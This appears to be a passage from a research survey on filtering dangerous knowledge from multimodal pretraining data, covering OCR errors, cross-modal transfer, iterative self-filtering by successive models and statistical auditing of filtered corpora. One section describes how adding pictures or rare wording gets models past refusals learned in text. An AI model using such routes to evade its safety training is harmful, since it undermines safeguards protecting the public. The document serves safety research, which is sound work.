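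The amount of computation OCR needs depends on the model and the hardware. If one processor transcribed two pages per second, a billion pages would take about 16 processor-years. CLUE with its largest model would need almost as much processor time for only a million pictures. For speech, some developers already do most of the necessary computation. The LongCat team transcribed its recordings with two recognisers to check their quality, so it could have run a text judge on the transcripts with little computation beyond what the judge itself needs.

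OCR also makes mistakes. The model that Reflection uses sometimes repeats itself endlessly or writes text for a blank page. A detector finds 92% of the pages with repetition and wrongly flags 0.06% of those without it. Reflection also discards a document if the average confidence of its transcription is below 0.8, or if more than 10% of its pages contain repetition. These checks catch obviously broken transcriptions but would probably miss a single misread word.

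Such errors matter most for short items. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* required two listed terms to flag a text. If OCR misread 5% of technical terms, with independent errors, a slide with exactly two listed terms would escape about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95²), but a page with ten would almost never escape.

A misread word matters less for a text model like Beam, because the model trains on the same faulty transcription that the judge receives. A model that trains on pictures of the pages may learn the correct word from a page that the judge passed by mistake. Developers of such models also need a rule for pages that the OCR can't read. Reflection leaves these pages out of its text corpus, but their pictures would stay in a multimodal corpus unless developers removed them too.

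### The LLaVA pretraining data

Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, filtered both the pictures and the captions of a real training set, the 558,000 captioned images for LLaVA's first training stage. They used three models:

- LlavaGuard rated the pictures under its nine categories of harm and flagged about 7,600.
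- Command R+, a language model from the company Cohere, checked LlavaGuard's ratings and explanations and confirmed 7,111 of the flags.
- Toxic-BERT, a classifier for offensive language, flagged 892 captions with a confidence above 80%.

Some pairs appeared on both lists, so the team removed 7,531 pairs in total, or 1.3% of the data. It follows that 6,639 pairs had only a flagged picture, 420 had only a flagged caption, and 472 had both. A filter that checked only captions would have left 88% of the removed pairs in the data.

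This doesn't mean that the captions hid 88% of the harm. LlavaGuard has categories for weapons and disasters, whereas Toxic-BERT detects insults, threats and obscenity, so Toxic-BERT makes no mistake when it passes a neutral caption under a picture of a gun. Command R+ could only reject flags that LlavaGuard had already raised, and it relied on LlavaGuard's description of each picture. Kanjula and colleagues leave human review of the cleaned data to future work.

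They also did not train a model on the cleaned data, so the study doesn't show whether the removal made LLaVA safer. Cleaning the data could not have removed much knowledge anyway, because LLaVA's developers use these pairs to train only the connector. The language model and the image encoder keep everything they learned earlier from far larger collections.

*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers removed chosen objects from the image-text data for a LLaVA model. They dropped a pair if its text named the object or if CLIP found the picture similar to "a photo of a" followed by the object's name. They needed the second check because captions can be wrong, such as a zebra labelled as a giraffe. The filter removed at most 9% of the data. After training, the language model inside LLaVA still recognised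 the missing objects when asked about them in text.

### Can a model say what it learned from pictures?

Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, invented 100 people and created pictures and written descriptions of each. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google, to name each person from one kind of data. They then tested it on new pictures and new descriptions of the same people. The table gives results from runs in which the model also learned each person's favourite number:

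| Fine-tuned on | Correct names from descriptions | Correct names from pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 100% | 35–36% |
| Pictures | 62–68% | 100% |

Guessing would be right about 1% of the time, which means much of the knowledge transferred in both directions, and more of it from pictures to text. If this applied to filtering, a model could answer many questions about a subject that filtering had left only in pictures. Larger versions of Gemma recalled more in both modalities, but the share that transferred hardly changed.

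Adding captioned pictures of other invented people increased the transfer, but adding ordinary captioned photographs did not. This could be a problem for developers who write new captions for their images. For example, detailed captions for acceptable pictures of pottery might help a model describe in text what it learned from pictures of crystalline glazes that the filter missed.

A model can also learn information that its task doesn't require. Wen and colleagues printed a person's favourite number on each picture but trained the model to give only the person's name. After 100 passes through the data, a statistical test could distinguish the right number from another person's with a score of about 70%, where 50% is chance. Attempts to extract the number from the model almost always failed. Training with the caption "Workshop, day two" would therefore probably not teach a model to reproduce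 the slide's text, though the slide may still have a detectable effect on the model.

The result was different when knowledge was spread over two lessons. Some models learned to name a person from a picture and, separately, to give a named person's favourite number. They could then give the number for 65% of the pictures and 27% of the descriptions. Models that had learned the names from descriptions could do so for only 5% and 11%. A model may therefore find it hard to reassemble a removed procedure from surviving fragments, but fragments in pictures still pose a risk.

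Training a model to forget something doesn't reliably remove the knowledge from both modalities either. Wen and colleagues tried to make a model forget people by training it further with wrong names. When a model had learned the people from pictures, training it on descriptions paired with wrong names mainly damaged its answers about descriptions, and it could still name most of the people from pictures.

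*BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of knowledge about everyday culture, found the opposite asymmetry. Fine-tuning four models on text questions raised their scores on picture questions by 16 points on average, while fine-tuning on picture questions raised their text scores by only 4. One model, PaliGemma2, gained 40 points from text training and the other three gained about 8 on average, so the overall average may overstate the difference between the two directions. Some of the gain may also come from practice with multiple-choice questions. The two studies tested different kinds of knowledge, and customs are easier to put into words than faces.

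A model can also apply knowledge from text to pictures without any matching image data. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026), researchers froze both the language model and the image encoder and trained only the connection between them. They removed all examples that paired a picture with the word for its broader category, such as "bird" for a picture of a robin. The combined model could still apply the category words to pictures, because the language model had already learned which things belong together. Developers who filter a subject out of their images but leave it in their text will probably see a similar result.

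### Knowledge that a model can draw but not describe

Transfer from pictures to text seems much weaker when a model learns by drawing. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce nine famous film posters and, separately, to describe them from memory. About 6% of the checked details were wrong in the pictures, compared with 45% in the descriptions. In a controlled test, the team taught two open models to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models drew hair, eyes and accessories well, but did little better than guessing when asked about these features in text. Training had changed only the language model part, so the part that failed to describe the people was the same one that had learned to draw them.

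Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, came closest to testing the case of the handbook page or the slide. They invented 350 facts, such as the number on a player's shirt, and trained three unified models to draw them. The prompts named the player but never the number, so only the pictures contained it. They then asked the models for the facts in text.

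In further runs, the models also received training on half of the facts that connected drawing, looking and answering within one response. The last two columns show how well they answered questions about the other half, which they had still met only in pictures:

| Model | Drawn correctly | Answered in text | Answered after connecting training | Same, but drawing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% | 17.1% | 20.6% |
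| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% | 28.6% | 34.9% |
| Guessing | | 16.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |

Without the additional training, only SenseNova-U1 scored above chance, and only slightly. It drew 88% of the shirt numbers correctly but could not state any of them. With the additional training, two of the three models scored clearly above chance on facts absent from their training text. When the models could draw a picture before answering, GLM-Omni's score on shirt numbers rose from 0% to 36%.

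A text-only exam can therefore greatly underestimate what a unified model knows after filtering. A model that seems to know nothing about glazes might draw a correct firing curve and then read the temperatures off its own drawing. The additional training covered the same kinds of invented facts as the test, so ordinary training data may connect the two abilities less well. The last two columns also use only 175 questions per model, so small differences are unreliable.

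*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes an experiment with computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The researchers removed a concept, such as the colour yellow, from the examples that taught a model to draw and kept it in the captions and questions about pictures, or did the reverse. Both sets of data still involved pictures. Colours and shapes did not transfer in either direction. Learning from captions and questions helped the model draw sizes, numbers of objects and positions that were missing from the drawing examples. Learning to draw helped it slightly with questions about the number of objects, but not with questions about the other concepts.

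The researchers fine-tuned the models for 2,000 steps on data that included the missing colour or shape. Models that could already draw it learned to answer questions about it faster than models that had never been trained on it, and their accuracy over this period was 13 to 27 percentage points higher on average. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a filtered unified model could appear ignorant in a text exam and yet be easier to retrain than the filtered models of *Deep Ignorance*. The team used the same random seed for every run, so the results don't show how much this advantage varies.

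No team seems to have published the most direct test, which would remove a subject from the text, leave it in pictures or recordings, and measure whether the model regains that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered models, so other researchers could attach an image encoder to one. They could then fine-tune one copy on ordinary captioned pictures and another on the same pictures plus scanned biology papers, and give both the biology exam. A speech version would need recorded lectures, and none of the transfer experiments above includes sound.

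### Do pictures weaken a model's refusals?

A model trained to refuse requests still contains the knowledge it withholds, and pictures can make it reveal more. Kanjula and colleagues cite a finding by Zou and colleagues that adding a picture to a request shifts a model's internal activity in a direction associated with safe requests, so the model refuses less often. Kanjula and colleagues also cite MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark in which a picture related to a harmful request helped get past a model's safety training.

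Aerni and colleagues showed that refusals learned in text may not cover everything a model can draw. They trained a model to refuse requests for one harmless category of picture. The model refused 89% of requests that used ordinary words for the category but only 24% of those that used a rare expression it had learned earlier.

These results don't show that a picture can restore knowledge that filtering removed, because the models had that knowledge all along. But a user can supply the missing facts directly by photographing a page and adding the photo to the prompt. Aerni and colleagues also see a risk in filtering pictures by searching their captions for certain words. Developers will miss pictures whose captions don't contain those words, and the model may learn to draw what those pictures show.

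### What developers report about their filters

Published accounts differ in which harms they filter for, and the figures they give often say little about the effect on a model:

| Work | Data | What the filter targets | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanjula and colleagues | Captioned images | Nine kinds of harm in pictures, offensive captions | Pairs flagged by each judge and removed |
| MONET | Captioned images | Sexual and other unsafe pictures | Images removed at each step |
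| LongCat-Next | Speech | Noise, duplicates, unreliable transcripts | Hours before and after filtering |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Text, including transcribed PDFs | Harmful content, personal data | Refusals by the finished model |

The number of removed items shows how much a filter discards, but not how much harm it misses or what the model would have learned from the rest. Kanjula and colleagues mention PixelProse, another collection of captioned images, whose creators checked it for child abuse images, personal data and toxicity. Those checks cover more kinds of harm than most of the works in the table, but they didn't test a trained model either.

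Reflection says it filtered out harmful content and personal data before pretraining, and reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These rates were measured after Beam had been extensively trained to refuse, so they don't show how much the filter contributed.

Developers of multimodal models could make their reports more useful by publishing separate counts for each modality and for the overlap. This would take almost no extra work, since their judges already produce these numbers. Readers can calculate from the LLaVA figures how many pairs a caption filter would have left in. Similar counts for scanned pages and recordings would show how often a text-only filter misses material that the same developers consider harmful.

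## Can a model curate its own corpus, and can people check the result?

In the experiments so far, developers usually filtered a corpus once, with a judge trained on other data. Young proposes repeating the filtering, with each new model judging the corpus it was trained on. People could then read the resulting corpus, which they can't do with a model's weights. Young presents this as a kind of scalable oversight, a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check piece by piece.

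### The loop and where it stops

The procedure is:

1. Train a model M₀ on the whole corpus C₀.
2. Have M₀ judge every document in C₀ by the constitution, as in ordinary constitutional filtering, and delete those that break it. The rest is C₁.
3. Train a new model M₁ from scratch on C₁ and have it filter C₁.
4. Continue until a model finds nothing to delete.

Developers would probably have to teach each new model to follow instructions before it could judge.

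Young calls the end point a self-consistent corpus, because the model trained on it approves of everything in it. If F(C) is what remains after a model trained on C has filtered C, then a self-consistent corpus C* satisfies F(C*) = C*. The loop has to end at such a point because a corpus is finite and deleted documents never return. Each pass either deletes something or ends the loop, so there can't be more deleting passes than documents. (This assumes that a second training run on the same corpus would give a model with the same verdicts.)

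The argument shows only that removal eventually stops. If the first model keeps every document, the original corpus is already self-consistent, even with all its harmful documents. The loop can also end with an empty corpus, if every model removes everything.

### How much does a second pass remove?

Young also calculates that if each pass removes a share p of the harmful documents still in the corpus, the share left after n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 80%, 20% of the harmful documents remain after one pass, 4% after two and 0.8% after three.

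Constant filter quality is a strong assumption after the first pass, though Young considers it a weak one. The harmful documents still in the corpus are the ones the previous judge missed, so they are probably harder to detect than average. If the next judge makes the same mistakes, it removes none of them, and 20% remain however often developers repeat the loop.

Real judges are likely to fall between these extremes. If two judges each miss a share q of the harmful documents, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss a share of q² + ρq(1 − q). For q = 20%, this gives:

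| Correlation between misses | Harmful documents left after two passes |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.0% |
| 0.21 | 7.4% |
| 0.39 | 10.2% |
| 1 (same mistakes) | 20.0% |

The two middle values come from studies of language models as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 0.39 for nine judges. If the average correlation between errors is ρ, k judges carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is 3.5 for the ten and 2.2 for the nine. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent.

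These judges weren't filtering a corpus, so the figures are only a rough guide. The correlation in Young's loop would probably be higher. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. Successive models in the loop would normally share a developer, a base architecture, the constitution and most of their training data. If a pass deleted 1% of the corpus, for example, the next model would still train on the rest.

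Very different judges can misread the same rule. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and specialised decision models apply written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at a high-effort setting. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading and unstated conventions. If either is the cause, developers would do better to rewrite the rule than to run another pass.

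### Does a cleaner corpus produce a better judge?

The loop could beat the formula if each model judged better than the one before, but two studies of toxic text suggest it would judge worse. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), researchers filtered toxic pages out of C4, a web corpus, and pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. They then fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text. The strictest filter removed 39% of the data and lowered the score on one hate speech test from 84.2 to 75.6. A filter that removed only 5% lowered it to 83.9.

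Having less data doesn't seem to be the reason, because filtering for quality improved recognition even when it removed about half the corpus. The best judge was trained on a corpus that left out the 8% of pages with the lowest toxicity scores.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a related result for models trained on mixtures of C4 and posts from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abuse. With more 4chan text, small classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the model's internal activity. The model also wrote more toxic text, but once the researchers steered it away from toxicity, it became less toxic than models trained on cleaner data.

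So p may fall from one pass to the next, although the loss was small for mild filters and may be different for rules about rare technical knowledge. Developers could keep a separate, unreleased judge that has learned from the harmful text, but the corpus would then reflect that judge's approval rather than that of the model trained on it.

Wrong flags also add up over several passes, as they do over the parts of a long item. With a false positive rate of 2% and independent mistakes, five passes would remove 9.6% of the acceptable documents. If every judge made the same mistakes as the first, the loss would stay at 2%, but later passes wouldn't remove any harmful documents that the first one missed.

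### The bound on lost capability

Young also gives a lower limit on how much useful material survives:

K ≥ 1 − S·|B| / |U|

- K is the share of useful documents that the filter keeps, which stands for the model's capability.
- S is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes, which stands for safety.
- |B| is the number of dual-use documents, which are both harmful and useful.
- |U| is the number of all useful documents, including the dual-use ones.

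The limit doesn't always hold. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 useful documents and 100 harmful ones, with 50 documents counted in both groups. A filter that removes exactly those 50 removes half the harmful documents, so S = 0.5. The formula gives a minimum K of 1 − 0.5 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.975, but the filter keeps only 950 of the 1,000 useful documents, so K = 0.95.

The formula gives the correct average if the filter removes dual-use documents at the same rate as other harmful ones and never removes a harmless useful document. Neither is likely. A judge may find a clearly written microbiology paper easier to flag than a rambling forum post with the same information. If |H| is the number of harmful documents, a limit that doesn't depend on which of them the filter removes is

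K ≥ 1 − min(S·|H|, |B|) / |U|

This gives a K of 0.95 in the example, but it still assumes no wrong flags, which can lower K more than removing the dual-use documents does. A false positive rate of 5% would remove, on average, another 47.5 of the 950 harmless useful documents and lower K to about 0.90. K also measures the share of useful documents kept, not the skills kept. A model can lose a skill when a few documents are removed, or keep it after many are removed.

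For code, the ratio |B| / |U| depends on which useful files are counted. Suppose a collection has 100 million useful files. One million are about security, and 600,000 of those could also help an attacker. If we count all the useful files, the ratio is 0.6%, and K is still 0.994 after a filter removes all 600,000. If we count only the security files, the ratio is 60% and K falls to 0.4. A general programming test might therefore show almost no loss even if the model had become much worse at repairing vulnerabilities.

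### Has anyone run the loop?

Young asks researchers who can pretrain models to test the proposal, but no one seems to have published such a test, even for text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on text. It also uses an existing model to improve the pretraining of a new one, but rewrites unsafe text instead of deleting it.

Tan and colleagues' method keeps the beginning of a passage, even if it is unsafe, and has the existing model rewrite the next 128 tokens. A judge then compares the original continuation, the rewritten one and the new model's own attempts, and training rewards the best. They argue that a model trained without any unsafe text can't learn to steer away from it. Maini and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their poor result with deletion.

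Tan and colleagues improved safety by 18.5% relative to ordinary training when they continued training a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and by 14.4% when they started from scratch. These results are for one round, and the judges were larger models from other projects, not earlier versions of the trained model. The safety prompt contained no constitution and only instructed the judge to decide whether a text was safe. Tan and colleagues also had to fine-tune the rewriting model because it otherwise refused to work on unsafe text. The judges in Young's loop might likewise refuse to assess the documents they are given.

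*IterAlign* (2024) repeatedly updates the constitution but leaves the pretraining corpus unchanged. In each round, GPT-4 reads a model's bad answers and writes new principles based on what is wrong with them, and the model uses these principles to revise its answers.

### Repeated filtering with images

A typical text-to-image model can't run Young's loop by itself because it generates pictures but can't judge them. Developers would need an outside judge such as LlavaGuard. Unless they change the judge or its threshold between passes, the remaining pictures will get the same scores as before and the second pass will remove nothing.

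CLIP, by contrast, can score its own training data. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, trained a CLIP model on 11.5 million captioned images, used it to select the 30% that matched their captions best, and trained a new model from scratch on those. They repeated this twice more and tested each model on 38 tasks:

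| Model | Who selected its training data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | No selection | 13.5 |
| Round 2 | Round 1 model | 14.6 |
| Round 3 | Round 2 model | 15.4 |
| Round 4 | Round 3 model | 15.6 |
| Comparison | OpenAI's CLIP | 15.8 |
| One run four times as long | No selection | 18.4 |

Each model scored higher than the one before, but the last gain was within the margin of error. A single run on unfiltered data, with as much training as the four rounds combined, did much better than any of them. This comparison matters less for a safety filter, because developers may accept a weaker model if it is safer. But they would still have to pay for a full training run with every pass.

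Nicolicioiu and colleagues selected from the full collection in every round, so a pair that an early model wrongly rejected could return. Young's loop deletes rejected documents permanently. Developers could change this by having later models judge the deleted documents again, but then the corpus could grow as well as shrink, and the proof that the loop stops would no longer apply.

The team also warns that a model trained only on its own selection can drift towards easy examples. Their final method therefore trains on the full collection and gives the selected pairs double weight. This remedy doesn't work for safety filtering, because the full collection includes the harmful items.

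### Models that judge their own pictures

Unified models, which can read and generate images, could act as both generator and judge in the loop. *SRUM* (2025) and *UniCorn* (2026) already have such a model judge its own pictures to improve their quality. Both rely on the finding that these models understand pictures better than they generate them. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) also reports a persistent gap between the two abilities in nine models.

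*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) uses a model's own judgments to make its pictures safer. The models it tests build pictures from a codebook, a fixed list of small visual patterns. A model generates pictures, labels the harmful ones, and rewrites their prompts to be safe. The researchers calculate how the patterns differ between the harmful and safe versions, remove that difference from the codebook, and fine-tune the codebook on safe pictures to restore quality.

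They repeated this for up to five rounds and added 100 pairs of harmful and safe prompts each time. Separate detectors, not the model itself, measured the share of harmful pictures:

| Category | At the start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | 300 pairs at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 12.8% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| Violence | 39.8% | 29.4% | 20.5% | 20.2% | 23.5% |
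| Self-harm | 40.2% | 30.9% | 22.5% | 22.2% | 24.4% |
| Shocking | 53.3% | 44.3% | 32.3% | 32.6% | 34.5% |

The improvement stopped after three rounds. The first round reduced violent pictures by about a quarter. If every round had done the same, as in Young's formula, 8.8% of pictures would have been violent after five rounds instead of 20.2%. Using 300 pairs at once achieved 85% to 92% of the reduction of three rounds, so most of the gain didn't depend on repetition.

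The model found 81% to 90% of the pictures that people considered harmful, depending on the category. Adding human labels lowered the share of pictures with hate speech from 12% to 10% and the share with fraud from 17% to 14%, but did not change the share with pornography. According to the paper, self-labelling and the spread of errors are inherent limits of such methods.

All of this changes a finished model's codebook, so it doesn't show whether a unified model could clean its own training data. Such a model may also have learned to draw things it can't describe, as in the experiments by Aerni and colleagues, in which case its written judgments might miss them.

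### What can a random sample prove?

Young claims that people can audit the final corpus. Anyone can open a single document and compare it with the constitution, but nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so auditors have to draw a sample.

Suppose auditors check 3,000 random images from a filtered corpus and find no violations. If the true violation rate were r, the probability of finding none would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is about 0.1%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In a corpus of 100 million images, there could still be as many as about 100,000 violations. To lower that limit to 100, the auditors would have to check about three million images and find no violations. If they recognise only half of the violations they see, both limits double.

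Whether a limit of 0.1% is low enough depends on the harm. According to the curve Friedrich and colleagues fitted to their image generators, if 0.1% of the training images were unsafe, the share of unsafe outputs would rise by only about half a percentage point. The same limit is far too high for child abuse images. LAION removed 2,236 suspect links from a dataset of 5.8 billion, and a random sample of 3,000 links would have had only about a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

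Sampling works better for checking what the filter removed. From 3,000 random deletions, auditors can estimate precision to within about two percentage points. They can also take extra samples where misses are most likely, such as items just below the threshold or items on which two different judges disagree. But finding no misses there is weak evidence about the rest of the corpus, as with MONET's hand inspection.

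Regular human checks can also make a repeated process more reliable. Yrjänäinen, Jonasson and Magnusson (2025), in *Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees*, study datasets that developers correct in rounds. After each round, people check a random sample of the changes, and the developers accept the round only if enough of them are right. If a round changes a share λ of the remaining errors and a share r of the changes are wrong, the number of errors is multiplied on average by

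1 − 2λ(1/2 − r)

With λ = 20% and r = 10%, the errors fall by 16% per round. Yrjänäinen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, all errors eventually disappear. They tested the method on records of the Swedish parliament.

For a constitutional filter, such checks could stop the loop from deleting more and more acceptable documents. But people check only the changes, so they wouldn't find errors that every judge misses. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that every remaining error has the same chance of being changed, much like Young's constant p. It also requires a verifiable right answer, such as who gave a parliamentary speech. Two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a dual-use paper should stay.

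### Reviewing videos, code and disturbing images

Checking a sample of the same size takes much longer for video than for images. At ten seconds per picture, one person can check 3,000 images in a little over eight hours. Watching 3,000 ten-minute videos takes 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. Reviewers could watch a ten-second clip from each video instead, but then the limit of 0.1% would apply to clips rather than whole videos, and reviewers would usually miss a single violent minute.

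Reviewers need to know the programming language and common attacks to tell whether an outsider can change a database query, whereas most people can tell whether a picture shows an injury. Reviewing 3,000 files at ten minutes each would also take 500 hours, and a careful author can hide a flaw that an expert won't notice in ten minutes. Static analysers can help, but if developers used the same analyser to filter the corpus, it will miss the same flaws again.

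For images, the reviewers' wellbeing can limit the audit. A random sample of what the filter kept should be mostly harmless. A sample of what it removed may be distressing, because at a precision of 50%, 3,000 deletions would include about 1,500 pictures of violence, abuse or other unsafe content. Developers can blur pictures until a reviewer asks for more detail, show them in greyscale, limit daily hours and provide psychological support. Blurring hides the details that distinguish a medical photograph from a violent one, so reviewers will need to see some pictures clearly. Only an organisation with legal permission can review a sample that might contain child abuse images.
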